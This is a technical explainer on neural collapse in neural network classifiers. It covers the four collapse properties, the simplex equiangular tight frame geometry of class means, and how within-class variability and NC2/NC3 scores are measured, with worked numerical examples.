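# Neural collapse: the geometry of learned class representations and the measurement of within-class variability

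## Class embeddings and the four properties of neural collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the final layers of a neural network classifier late in its training. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. As the pattern develops, the points of each class draw together until they nearly coincide, and the class centres settle into a symmetric arrangement in which each is equally far from every other. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the pattern in three network designs on seven standard datasets, named it, and divided it into four properties, now labelled NC1 to NC4. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews the theory of these properties, including the unsettled question of what collapse on the training data implies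 for new data.

Two other phenomena have similar names. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes representation collapse, a failure of self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data) in which a network maps many distinct inputs to nearly the same point and class structure disappears. Neural collapse, by contrast, merges points only within a class and keeps the classes apart. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) surveys model collapse, which affects generative models rather than classifiers. Their output loses quality and variety when developers train each generation on synthetic data from earlier ones.

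### Features and the linear classifier

A classifier assigns an input, say a photograph, to one of K classes. Deep networks do this in two stages. All the layers except the last compute a vector h of d numbers, the feature (or embedding) of the input. The last layer is linear and converts the feature into K scores, one for each class:

$$s = Wh + b$$

Here W is a K × d weight matrix and b is a bias vector of length K. The score of class k is $\langle w_k, h\rangle + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the k-th row of W and $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ is the inner product. The network predicts the class with the highest score. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, K is 10 and d is often 512.

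The last layer can only divide the feature space with flat boundaries, since classes $j$ and $k$ tie on the hyperplane $\langle w_j - w_k, h\rangle + b_j - b_k = 0$. Anything the earlier layers have learned about the classes must therefore show up in where the features lie, which is why researchers study their geometry so closely.

Suppose the training set has n examples of each class, Kn in all, and let $h_{k,i}$ be the feature of the i-th example of class k. The original account of neural collapse depends on this assumption of equal class sizes.

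### Losses, weight decay and the terminal phase

The training error is the share of training examples that the network puts in the wrong class. It moves in jumps, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Training instead minimises a smooth quantity, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$L_{CE} = -\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}\log\frac{\exp(\langle w_k, h_{k,i}\rangle + b_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\langle w_j, h_{k,i}\rangle + b_j)}$$

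The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss is small when that probability is close to 1 on every example. The main alternative is the squared-error loss, half the average of $\|Wh_{k,i} + b - y_k\|^2$, where the target $y_k$ has a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found that networks trained on squared error also show neural collapse and reach test accuracy comparable to those trained on cross-entropy. They preferred squared error for theory because it is easier to analyze mathematically.

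Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after training error reaches zero. Suppose a three-class network gives an example the scores 2, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The network assigns that class a probability of 0.79, for a loss of 0.24. Doubling every entry of W and b changes the scores to 4, 0 and 0, which lowers the loss to 0.036 without changing the predicted class. No finite scores bring cross-entropy to zero, so an optimiser that minimises this loss alone can keep enlarging the weights indefinitely.

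Weight decay restrains that growth. In its classic form it adds a penalty to the loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|W\|^2 + \|\theta\|^2)$, where θ stands for the weights of the earlier layers, the double bars for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and λ for a small positive constant. The penalty adds a term λW to the gradient for W, so each training step pulls the weights a little towards zero. Many current optimisers instead multiply the weights by a number just below one at every step. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the penalty "coupled" weight decay and the direct shrinkage "decoupled" weight decay. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent. They differ when the optimiser adds momentum or, like Adam, rescales the gradient entry by entry, because it then transforms the penalty's λW term along with the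 rest of the gradient.

The terminal phase of training begins at the epoch (one full pass through the training data) when the training error first reaches zero, and continues until training ends. During this phase the error stays at about zero while the loss keeps falling. Han and colleagues cite work in which training past the point of memorisation still improved performance on unseen data, though they add that stopping early can help when the data are noisy or scarce. Researchers often use a looser threshold than zero error. Zhao and colleagues, for example, analysed the runs that had reached at least 99% training accuracy.

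### Means and covariances

The description of neural collapse needs only averages and spreads of the features. The class mean is the average feature of one class, and the global mean is the average of the K class means:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{k,i}, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k$$

With equal class sizes, μ_G is also the average of all the features. With unequal sizes the two differ. If there are two classes, with 90 and 10 examples, the average of all features lies nine tenths of the way from the smaller class's mean to the larger's, while μ_G stays at the midpoint. The centred class mean $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ gives the position of class k relative to μ_G. The K centred class means sum to zero, so the subspace they span, called the class-mean subspace, has at most K−1 dimensions.

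A covariance matrix describes how a cloud of points is spread around its centre. In d dimensions it is a d by d matrix Σ, the average over the points of $vv^\top$, where v is a point's deviation from the centre. The diagonal entries are the variances along the coordinate axes, and the other entries show whether two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. For any direction u of length one, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the variance along u. The trace (the sum of the diagonal) is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. The cloud is flat in any direction where the variance is zero, and the whole matrix is zero only if all the points coincide.

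Three such matrices matter for a classifier. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how features scatter around their own class means, the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around the global mean, and the total covariance Σ_T ignores the labels and describes how all the features scatter around the global mean:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k m_k^\top$$

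$$\Sigma_T = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_G)(h_{k,i}-\mu_G)^\top = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$$

The identity on the right follows from writing each deviation as $h_{k,i}-\mu_G = (h_{k,i}-\mu_k) + m_k$ and multiplying out. The cross terms vanish because each class's deviations from its own mean sum to zero.

A small case shows the matrices at work. Take two classes in the plane, with features (4, 1) and (2, −1) for class A and (−2, 1) and (−4, −1) for class B. The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the global mean is the origin. Every feature deviates from its class mean by (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so

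$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_T = \begin{pmatrix}10&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The class means differ only horizontally, so Σ_B has a single non-zero entry. The within-class scatter runs along the diagonal of the plane.

### The four properties

Each property describes a limit that the features and the last layer approach during the terminal phase of training.

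NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class converge to their class mean.

$$\Sigma_W \to 0$$

In NC2, the centred class means converge to a simplex equiangular tight frame. They become equally long, and every pair becomes separated by the same angle, the largest that K vectors can all have with one another.

$$\|m_k\| - \|m_j\| \to 0, \qquad \frac{\langle m_k, m_j\rangle}{\|m_k\|\,\|m_j\|} \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (k \neq j)$$

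NC3, convergence to self-duality: the classifier's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's centred mean.

$$\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{m_k}{\|m_k\|} \to 0$$

NC4, simplification to the nearest class centre: the classifier comes to choose whichever class mean lies closest to the feature.

$$\arg\max_k\,(\langle w_k, h\rangle + b_k) \;\to\; \arg\min_k\,\|h - \mu_k\|$$

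The nearest-mean rule is close to being a consequence of NC2 and NC3. Suppose the centred class means all have the same length r, and each weight vector is the same positive multiple of its class's centred mean, $w_k = \alpha m_k$. For any feature h,

$$\|h - \mu_k\|^2 = \|h - \mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle m_k, h - \mu_G\rangle + r^2$$

Only the middle term depends on k, so the nearest class mean is that of the class with the largest $\langle m_k, h - \mu_G\rangle$, or equivalently the largest $\langle w_k, h\rangle - \langle w_k, \mu_G\rangle$. The linear classifier picks the same class if its bias is $b_k = -\langle w_k, \mu_G\rangle$ plus any constant shared by all classes. Han and colleagues derive this bias, with 1/K as the constant, as the optimum for squared error without weight decay.

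This argument doesn't use the angles in NC2 or require the features to have gathered at their means, so NC4 can hold in networks that are far from collapsed. Zhao and colleagues found that it held whenever training accuracy was near 100%, regardless of NC1, NC2 and NC3, and they left it out of their main analysis as redundant. Published values of NC4 aren't always directly comparable because conventions differ. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of test features on which the two rules agree, which rises to 1, whereas Kothapalli counts disagreements on the training set, which fall to 0.

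The other properties can also occur separately, although the 2020 account presents all four as deeply interconnected. Zhao and colleagues trained small image classifiers with several optimisers and, for each one, selected the run with the best alignment between weights and class means. With AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled weight decay, the measures of within-class variability and of distance from the simplex fell to 0.01 and 0.14, as low as with any other optimiser. The measure of misalignment, however, was 0.49, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the other optimisers. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse, and the conditions that produce it are still an open question.

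### NC1 as a property and NC1 as a score

The name NC1 does double duty in the literature. It denotes the property that Σ_W tends to zero, and also a number that researchers compute to see how far a network has moved towards that property. The number, called the NC1 score from here on, is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$$

where Tr is the trace and $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, a matrix that inverts Σ_B on the class-mean subspace and gives zero on every other direction. A lower score means a more collapsed network.

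The score and the property are not equivalent. Han and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 2020 paper wrote Σ_W → 0 "for rhetorical simplicity" but plotted within-class scatter relative to between-class scatter. The relative version is preferable because rescaling the features doesn't change it. If all the features are multiplied by 10 and W is divided by 10, the predictions and the score stay the same, but Σ_W grows a hundredfold.

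In the two-class example the score is (1/9)/2, or about 0.056. If the class means move out to (30, 0) and (−30, 0) with the same scatter around them, the score drops to about 0.0006 even though Σ_W is unchanged. If instead the vertical scatter grows, so that the deviations become (1, 10) and (−1, −10), the score stays at 0.056, because the class means do not differ vertically and the pseudo-inverse discards that direction. A falling score can therefore result from classes moving apart as well as from classes tightening, and the score does not measure scatter perpendicular to the class-mean subspace.

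The NC1 score does not reach zero in a real network. Training sets usually contain far more examples than the feature has dimensions, and Han and colleagues observed that Σ_W kept its full rank throughout training, even as it shrank relative to Σ_B. There is no agreed value below which a network counts as collapsed. Zhao and colleagues compare each measure with its value in the untrained network and with the smallest value in any of their runs, partly because the measures have different scales. Their lowest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while the NC1 score could go ten times lower.

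Even an NC1 score of exactly zero would not establish the other three properties. In *CÆNL*, a study of classifiers that choose which examples to have labelled, Alqithami (2026) notes that one ratio of scatters cannot verify the simplex angles, the alignment of the classifier or the nearest-mean rule. For example, three classes whose features sit exactly at 0, 1 and 10 on a line have an NC1 score of zero, but their means are far from forming the equilateral triangle that NC2 requires.

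## The simplex that class means form

NC2 requires the class means to form a regular simplex centered on the global mean, so that every two class means are the same distance apart. With two classes the simplex is a line segment, with three an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. With more than four classes it needs more than three dimensions, but the same formula describes it for any number of classes.

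*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* defines the arrangement, the simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF), through a K × K matrix whose columns are the vertices:

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

Here I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of K ones. The formula starts from K perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of I. The second term subtracts 1/K from every coordinate, which moves the centre of the K points to the origin. The shifted vectors have length √((K−1)/K), and the factor in front scales them back to length 1.

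A general simplex ETF is any matrix $\alpha U M^\star$, where α is a positive number and U is a d × K matrix with orthonormal columns. Multiplying by U maps the simplex into the d-dimensional feature space without changing its shape. NC2 therefore specifies the shape that the class means form, but not its size or orientation.

With K = 2, the columns of $M^\star$ are (0.707, −0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which point in opposite directions. With K = 3, they are (0.816, −0.408, −0.408) and its two rearrangements. Any two have an inner product of −1/2, so they are 120° apart. All three lie in the plane where the coordinates sum to zero. With K = 4, they are (0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289) and its three rearrangements, which have inner products of −1/3 and point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

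| Classes K | Dimensions spanned | Cosine between two vertices | Angle | Distance between two vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 180° | 2.000 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.500 | 120° | 1.732 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.333 | 109.5° | 1.633 |
| 10 | 9 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.491 |
| 100 | 99 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 1.421 |

As K grows, the angle shrinks towards a right angle. With a hundred classes, the largest angle that every pair of class means can share is less than one degree more than a right angle.

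### Why the cosine is −1/(K−1)

The value follows from the fact that centred vectors sum to zero. Suppose $v_1, \dots, v_K$ all have length r, sum to zero, and have the same cosine c for every pair. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives K squared lengths and K(K−1) inner products:

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = Kr^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use nearly the same expansion to show that no arrangement is more spread out. Take any K unit vectors $u_k$, without assuming that they sum to zero or have equal angles, and let ρ be the largest cosine between any two of them. This is the cosine of the closest pair, so spreading the vectors out means making ρ small. A squared length cannot be negative, and no inner product exceeds ρ, so

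$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_k u_k\Big\|^2 \le K + K(K-1)\rho \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If ρ equals the bound, both inequalities become equalities, so every pair of vectors has cosine −1/(K−1) and the vectors sum to zero. The simplex is therefore the only arrangement, up to rotation and reflection, that maximizes the distance between its closest pair.

The supplement to the 2020 paper proves a version for distances that also allows vectors shorter than 1. Any such set has a smallest enclosing sphere with a radius below 1. Expanding that sphere to radius 1 moves every pair of points further apart, so only sets of vectors of length 1 can be optimal. For those, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, and the closest pair can be at most √(2K/(K−1)) apart, the distance given in the table.

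### How many dimensions the simplex needs

The matrix of inner products between the vertices, called the Gram matrix, is

$$M^{\star\top}M^\star = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

The Gram matrix of the centered, unit-length class means has the eigenvalue K/(K−1) repeated K−1 times and the eigenvalue 0 once, for the direction **1**. Its rank is K−1, so the simplex spans K−1 dimensions and fits in a d-dimensional feature space whenever d ≥ K−1.

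The 2020 definition nonetheless assumes d ≥ K, because the matrix U has K mutually perpendicular columns and so needs at least K dimensions. The simplex leaves one of those dimensions unused, because every column of $M^\star$ is perpendicular to **1**. The triangle with corners (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) is a simplex with K = 3 and d = 2, but the definition excludes it because a 2 × 3 matrix U cannot have three mutually perpendicular columns.

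Papers disagree on how many feature dimensions d are needed to arrange K class means in a simplex. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the stricter requirement, d ≥ K, whereas Lu and Steinerberger use d ≥ K−1. *RST* (2026), which assigns simplex vertices to a generative network in advance instead of learning them, constructs the simplex for any d ≥ K−1 by placing it in a (K−1)-dimensional subspace and setting the remaining coordinates to zero. A network with 512-dimensional features can therefore arrange up to 513 class means in a simplex, one more than the stricter requirement allows. With more classes, the means need a different spread-out arrangement.

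The name "equiangular tight frame" comes from frame theory, which studies sets of vectors used to represent signals. A set of vectors $u_k$ is a tight frame if $\sum_k\langle x,u_k\rangle^2$ is the same multiple of $\|x\|^2$ for every vector x. For the simplex, that multiple is K/(K−1), but only when x lies in the class-mean subspace. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that a simplex ETF in a larger space is not a tight frame of that space, because the sum is zero for any x perpendicular to all the vertices.

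Not every equiangular tight frame is a simplex, because frame theory requires only that the absolute values of the cosines be equal. Six vectors along the long diagonals of an icosahedron form an equiangular tight frame in three dimensions, with pairwise cosines of 1/√5 or −1/√5. In the neural collapse literature, "ETF" almost always means the simplex.

### Measures of NC2

Trained networks only approach the simplex, so researchers measure the distance that remains. The 2020 paper tracks lengths and angles separately. For lengths it uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the K values $\|m_k\|$ divided by their average. For angles it uses the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes, and also the average absolute deviation of each cosine from its ideal value:

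$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\left|\cos(m_j,m_k)+\frac{1}{K-1}\right|$$

All three numbers are zero for an exact simplex. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) also treats equal lengths and equal angles separately, while *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses only the average absolute deviation as its NC2 score.

A score of exactly zero implies that the centred class means have equal lengths, even though the score leaves lengths out, because the means sum to zero and vectors whose cosines all equal −1/(K−1) can do so only if their lengths are equal. With four or more classes, equal lengths do not imply a score of zero. For example, centred class means at the corners of a rectangle, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), all have length √5, so the coefficient of variation of their lengths is zero. Their cosines are 0.6, −0.6 and −1, whereas the simplex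 requires −1/3 for every pair. The standard deviation of the cosines is 0.68, and their average absolute deviation from −1/3 is 0.62.

With two or three classes, NC2 requires less checking. Two centred class means are always exact opposites, so every two-class network with distinct class means satisfies NC2, even before training. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero always form an equilateral triangle, so for K = 3 only the lengths need checking.

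*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses a single number instead. It subtracts the ideal Gram matrix from the K × K matrix of pairwise cosines and takes the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The rectangle scores 2.36. Because the Frobenius norm sums the squared errors without averaging them, it grows with the number of classes. If every cosine is off by 0.05, the average absolute deviation is 0.05 for any K, but the Frobenius distance is 0.47 for ten classes and 5.0 for a hundred. Another version divides the whole matrix of inner products by its Frobenius norm without first scaling each vector to length 1, so unequal lengths also raise the score. Some researchers compute this version from the classifier's weight vectors instead of the class means. NC2 scores from different papers are comparable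 only when the formulas match.

A low value can also have little to do with training. A hundred class means pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions would have an average absolute deviation of only about 0.035, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as are the class means of a hundred-class simplex. This is another reason to compare scores with those of the untrained network, as Zhao and colleagues do. In a small network they trained on images of clothing with stochastic gradient descent, following the 2020 recipe, the NC1 score fell by 99.3%, to 0.05. The NC2 score fell by only 63%, to 0.29, and the NC3 score by 75%, to 0.35, so the features collapsed toward their means far more completely than the means approached a simplex.

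### Measures of NC3

Let M be the d × K matrix whose columns are the centred class means. The 2020 paper measures self-duality by scaling the classifier and this matrix to the same overall size and taking the squared distance between them:

$$\left\|\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{M}{\|M\|_F}\right\|_F^2$$

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* uses 1 minus the average cosine between each weight vector $w_k$ and its class's $m_k$. The 2020 number is exactly twice this cosine measure when the weight vectors all have equal length and the centred class means do too. Otherwise the factor of two may not hold, because the 2020 number also depends on whether classes with longer means have proportionally longer weight vectors.

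Both versions are sensitive to adding the same vector to every row of W. This changes the angles between weight vectors and class means, but it shifts all K scores of an input by the same amount, so the predicted class and the cross-entropy loss stay the same. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* avoids the problem by subtracting the average row from W before computing NC3.

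Zhao and colleagues use the same quantity as a diagnostic score, NC0, which is the squared length of the sum of the weight vectors, divided by K. Centred class means sum to zero, so weight vectors proportional to them must also sum to zero. NC2 and NC3 together therefore imply that NC0 goes to zero, provided the weights stay bounded. A network whose NC0 stays large cannot be fully collapsed, but a small NC0 does not establish collapse. In the clothing experiment, NC0 ended at about 0.0002 with stochastic gradient descent and at 5.33 with AdamW, far above its starting value.

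### The average cosine is not evidence

It is tempting to average the cosines over all pairs of classes and check whether the result is close to −1/(K−1). Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a study of language models, proves that this check is empty. For any centred vectors $m_1, \dots, m_K$,

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\langle m_j,m_k\rangle = -\frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|m_k\|^2$$

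The proof is the same expansion of $\|\sum_k m_k\|^2 = 0$ as above, without assuming that the angles are equal. If the lengths are equal, dividing by the squared length shows that the average cosine is −1/(K−1) for every configuration.

The rectangle illustrates the identity, since 0.6, −0.6 and −1 average to −1/3. A more extreme case has ten classes, five with the centred mean v and five with −v. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/9, the ideal value for ten classes. Yet the five classes in each group have identical means, so no classifier could use the means to tell them apart.

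Abrahao had made this mistake in an earlier version of the study, which grouped a language model's tokens (words and word fragments) into ten categories. The average cosine between the category means was about −0.10, and Abrahao took its closeness to −0.111 as a sign of a simplex. Random groupings of the same data scored as well or better, and Abrahao withdrew the paper before review.

The spread of the cosines does provide evidence. The objection does not apply to the 2020 paper, because its average absolute deviation takes the absolute value of each pair's deviation before averaging, so cosines that are too high cannot cancel cosines that are too low. In the ten-class example, both this measure and the standard deviation of the cosines are 0.99.

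The identity is exact when the global mean is the unweighted average of the class means. If the classes differ in size and the global mean is the average of all the features, a weighted form of the identity holds instead, and the unweighted average cosine can differ from −1/(K−1). Unequal lengths of the centred class means also shift this average. A gap between the average cosine and −1/(K−1) may therefore reflect only differences in class size or in the lengths of the means.

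### How NC1 and NC2 lead to NC3 and NC4

The 2020 paper proves that if the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly, the best classifier for those features satisfies NC3 and NC4. For squared-error loss the starting point is a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. They held the features fixed and found the weights and biases that minimise the loss:

$$W = \frac{1}{K}M^\top\Sigma_T^\dagger, \qquad b = \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1} - W\mu_G$$

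This is close to linear discriminant analysis, the classification method R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, except that Fisher's version uses Σ_W instead of Σ_T. The formula alone does not determine the classifier's geometry, but the two assumptions about the features narrow it down.

NC1 removes the within-class scatter. With Σ_W = 0, the total covariance equals the between-class covariance, which is $\frac{1}{K}MM^\top$. The factors of 1/K cancel, and

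$$W = M^\top(MM^\top)^\dagger = M^\dagger$$

so the classifier is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of centred class means.

NC2 then turns the pseudo-inverse into a rescaled transpose. If every centred class mean has length r, the Gram matrix $M^\top M$ is r² times the ideal one. Its non-zero eigenvalues are therefore all equal to $r^2K/(K-1)$. For a matrix with this property, the pseudo-inverse is the transpose divided by that eigenvalue:

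$$W = \alpha M^\top, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K-1}{Kr^2}$$

Each weight vector is now the same positive multiple of its class's centred mean, which is NC3.

The bias of class k is $1/K - \langle w_k,\mu_G\rangle$. NC4 follows too, because the earlier argument for the nearest-mean rule relies on exactly this bias, equal lengths and proportional weight vectors. A feature at the mean of class k has a score of (K−1)/K + 1/K = 1 for its own class and −1/K + 1/K = 0 for every other class. These scores equal the training targets, so the loss is zero.

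NC1 alone does not guarantee NC3. Suppose the features of four classes sit exactly at the corners of the rectangle. The optimal weight vector for the class at (2, 1) is (0.125, 0.25). It leans towards the direction in which the means are less spread out, and its cosine with the class mean is only 0.8. NC3 therefore fails even though the features have collapsed and the class means have equal lengths.

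NC4 can also fail. With three classes at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, the weights that minimise squared error are proportional to the centred means, which have unequal lengths. An example at 1 scores 0.49 for the class at 0 and 0.45 for its own, so this classifier mislabels the whole middle class, which the nearest-mean rule would label correctly.

For cross-entropy, the 2020 paper proves the same implication with the max-margin classifier, because gradient descent converges to that classifier's direction when the features are fixed and linearly separable. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights for which the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least 1 on each example.

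Both theorems assume collapsed features and do not explain why training would produce them. They also depend on how the classifier is fitted. The poor alignment that Zhao and colleagues found with AdamW does not contradict them, because AdamW is not plain gradient descent and need not reach the max-margin classifier, and because the features in those runs satisfied NC1 and NC2 only approximately. In the clothing experiment, for instance, the NC2 score ended at 0.54 with AdamW and 0.29 with stochastic gradient descent.

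## Computing the NC1 score

The theorems that derive NC3 and NC4 assume that the features have collapsed completely, with Σ_W = 0. Real networks don't reach that state, and the NC1 score, $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$, measures how far they are from it.

1. Run examples of every class through the network with its weights held fixed, and record the feature h of each example.
2. Average the features of each class to get the class means, then average the class means to get the global mean.
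3. Form Σ_W from the deviations of the features from their class means, and Σ_B from the centred class means.
4. Compute the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B.
5. Multiply Σ_W by this pseudo-inverse.
6. Add up the diagonal entries of the product.
7. Divide by K.

Take three classes in three dimensions, with six examples each and the global mean at the origin. The class means are (2, 0, 0), (−1, √3, 0) and (−1, −√3, 0), the corners of an equilateral triangle. In every class, two examples lie 0.548 to either side of the mean along the first axis, two lie 0.548 to either side along the second, and two lie 1.225 to either side along the third. Averaging the squared deviations gives variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so

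$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.5), \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,2,\,0), \qquad \Sigma_B^\dagger = \mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$$

The product Σ_WΣ_B† is diag(0.05, 0.05, 0). Its trace is 0.1, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.033.

### Why the formula needs a pseudo-inverse

An ordinary inverse undoes a multiplication, but in the example Σ_B maps both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) to zero, so no matrix can undo it. He and Su (2022) point out in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* that Σ_B usually has no inverse, because networks typically have more feature dimensions than classes. With ten classes and 512-dimensional features, Σ_B maps a subspace of at least 503 dimensions to zero.

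Write Σ_B in terms of its eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_r$, the perpendicular unit directions along which the class means vary, and its non-zero eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$, the variances of the class means along them. The pseudo-inverse keeps the directions and replaces each eigenvalue by its reciprocal:

$$\Sigma_B^\dagger = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,u_iu_i^\top, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{u_i^\top\Sigma_Wu_i}{\lambda_i}$$

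If K−1 is at least d, Σ_B can have full rank, in which case its pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse. K−1 was larger than d when Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained two small image models with 192 and 384 feature dimensions on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Noise divided by signal

Each term in the sum on the right is the within-class variance in one direction divided by the between-class variance in that direction. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* describes the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, a standard quantity in multivariate statistics that helps predict misclassification. The signal is the differences between class means, and the noise is the scatter around those means. A network's features change in scale and orientation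 as it trains. Multiplying by Σ_B† puts the noise from every epoch into a common frame of reference, making scores comparable across epochs.

The sum has at most K−1 terms but the formula divides by K, so when all K−1 directions are present, the score is the average ratio multiplied by (K−1)/K. In the example, both ratios are 0.05 and the score is two thirds of that. The reduction is largest with two classes, where the score is half the single ratio. The score for Zhao and colleagues' clothing classifier must have started near 7, given how far it fell, so in the untrained network the noise was several times the signal in an average direction.

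Fisher's linear discriminant analysis uses the same two matrices, but with Σ_W in the denominator. It finds the direction u that maximizes $u^\top\Sigma_Bu / u^\top\Sigma_Wu$. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) summarizes this comparison in one number, the Fisher ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B)/K$, which grows as the classes separate. Computing this ratio requires an invertible Σ_W, and hence at least d + K examples.

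The Fisher ratio sums signal over noise across directions, while the NC1 score sums noise over signal, so the two are not reciprocals. In the example the Fisher ratio is (20 + 20)/3, or 13.3. If the scatter along the second axis shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the Fisher ratio rises to 673, but the NC1 score only falls from 0.033 to 0.017. A single well-separated direction can make the Fisher ratio very large, whereas a low NC1 score requires low noise in every direction along which the class means differ.

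### The same score from the class means alone

There is an equivalent form that avoids both covariance matrices. Let M again be the d × K matrix whose columns are the centred class means. Since $\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}MM^\top$, its pseudo-inverse is $K(M^\dagger)^\top M^\dagger$. The K cancels the 1/K in the score, and

$$\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger) = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}\left\|M^\dagger(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)\right\|^2$$

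The score is therefore the average squared length of $M^\dagger(h-\mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean of the example's own class.

As above, M† is the classifier that minimises squared error when the features have collapsed. With its matching bias, it outputs exactly the training targets (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) at every class mean whenever the centred class means span K−1 dimensions, even if they do not form a simplex. For a feature h in class k, the outputs differ from the targets by $M^\dagger(h-\mu_k)$. The NC1 score is therefore this classifier's average squared error, summed over its K outputs, on the examples used for the measurement.

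In the three-class example,

$$M^\dagger = \begin{pmatrix}1/3&0&0\\-1/6&\sqrt3/6&0\\-1/6&-\sqrt3/6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An example of the first class that lies 0.548 beyond its mean along the first axis gets the scores 1.183, −0.091 and −0.091, for a squared error of 0.05. In each class, the four examples that deviate along the first or second axis have this error, and the two that deviate along the third axis get exactly the target scores. The average squared error is 4 × 0.05/6, or 0.033, as before.

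This reading also gives a bound on the classifier's error rate. At each class mean, M† scores the correct class 1 higher than any other, so it can mislabel an example only if two of the K scores change by a combined total of at least 1, which requires a squared error of at least 1/2. The share of mislabeled examples is therefore at most twice the NC1 score. A score of 0.033 guarantees an error rate below 7%, while a score above 0.5 gives no guarantee. Because the bound must hold for every possible distribution of features, it is loose for most. In the example, the classifier makes no mistakes.

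The second form also takes less computation. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B can take a lot of computation for large models. With 4,096-dimensional features and ten classes, Σ_B has 16.8 million entries, whereas M has 40,960. One pass through the data gives the class means, and a second pass adds up the squared lengths one example at a time, without storing Σ_W. When K is much larger than d, this advantage disappears because the d × d matrices are smaller than M. Even then, the program can skip the full matrix multiplication, because the trace of a product of two symmetric matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

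### Scatter outside the class-mean subspace

As in the earlier two-class example, scatter perpendicular to the class-mean subspace does not affect the score. Raising the third variance from 0.5 to 5 leaves the score at 0.033, although the total within-class variance rises from 0.7 to 5.2.

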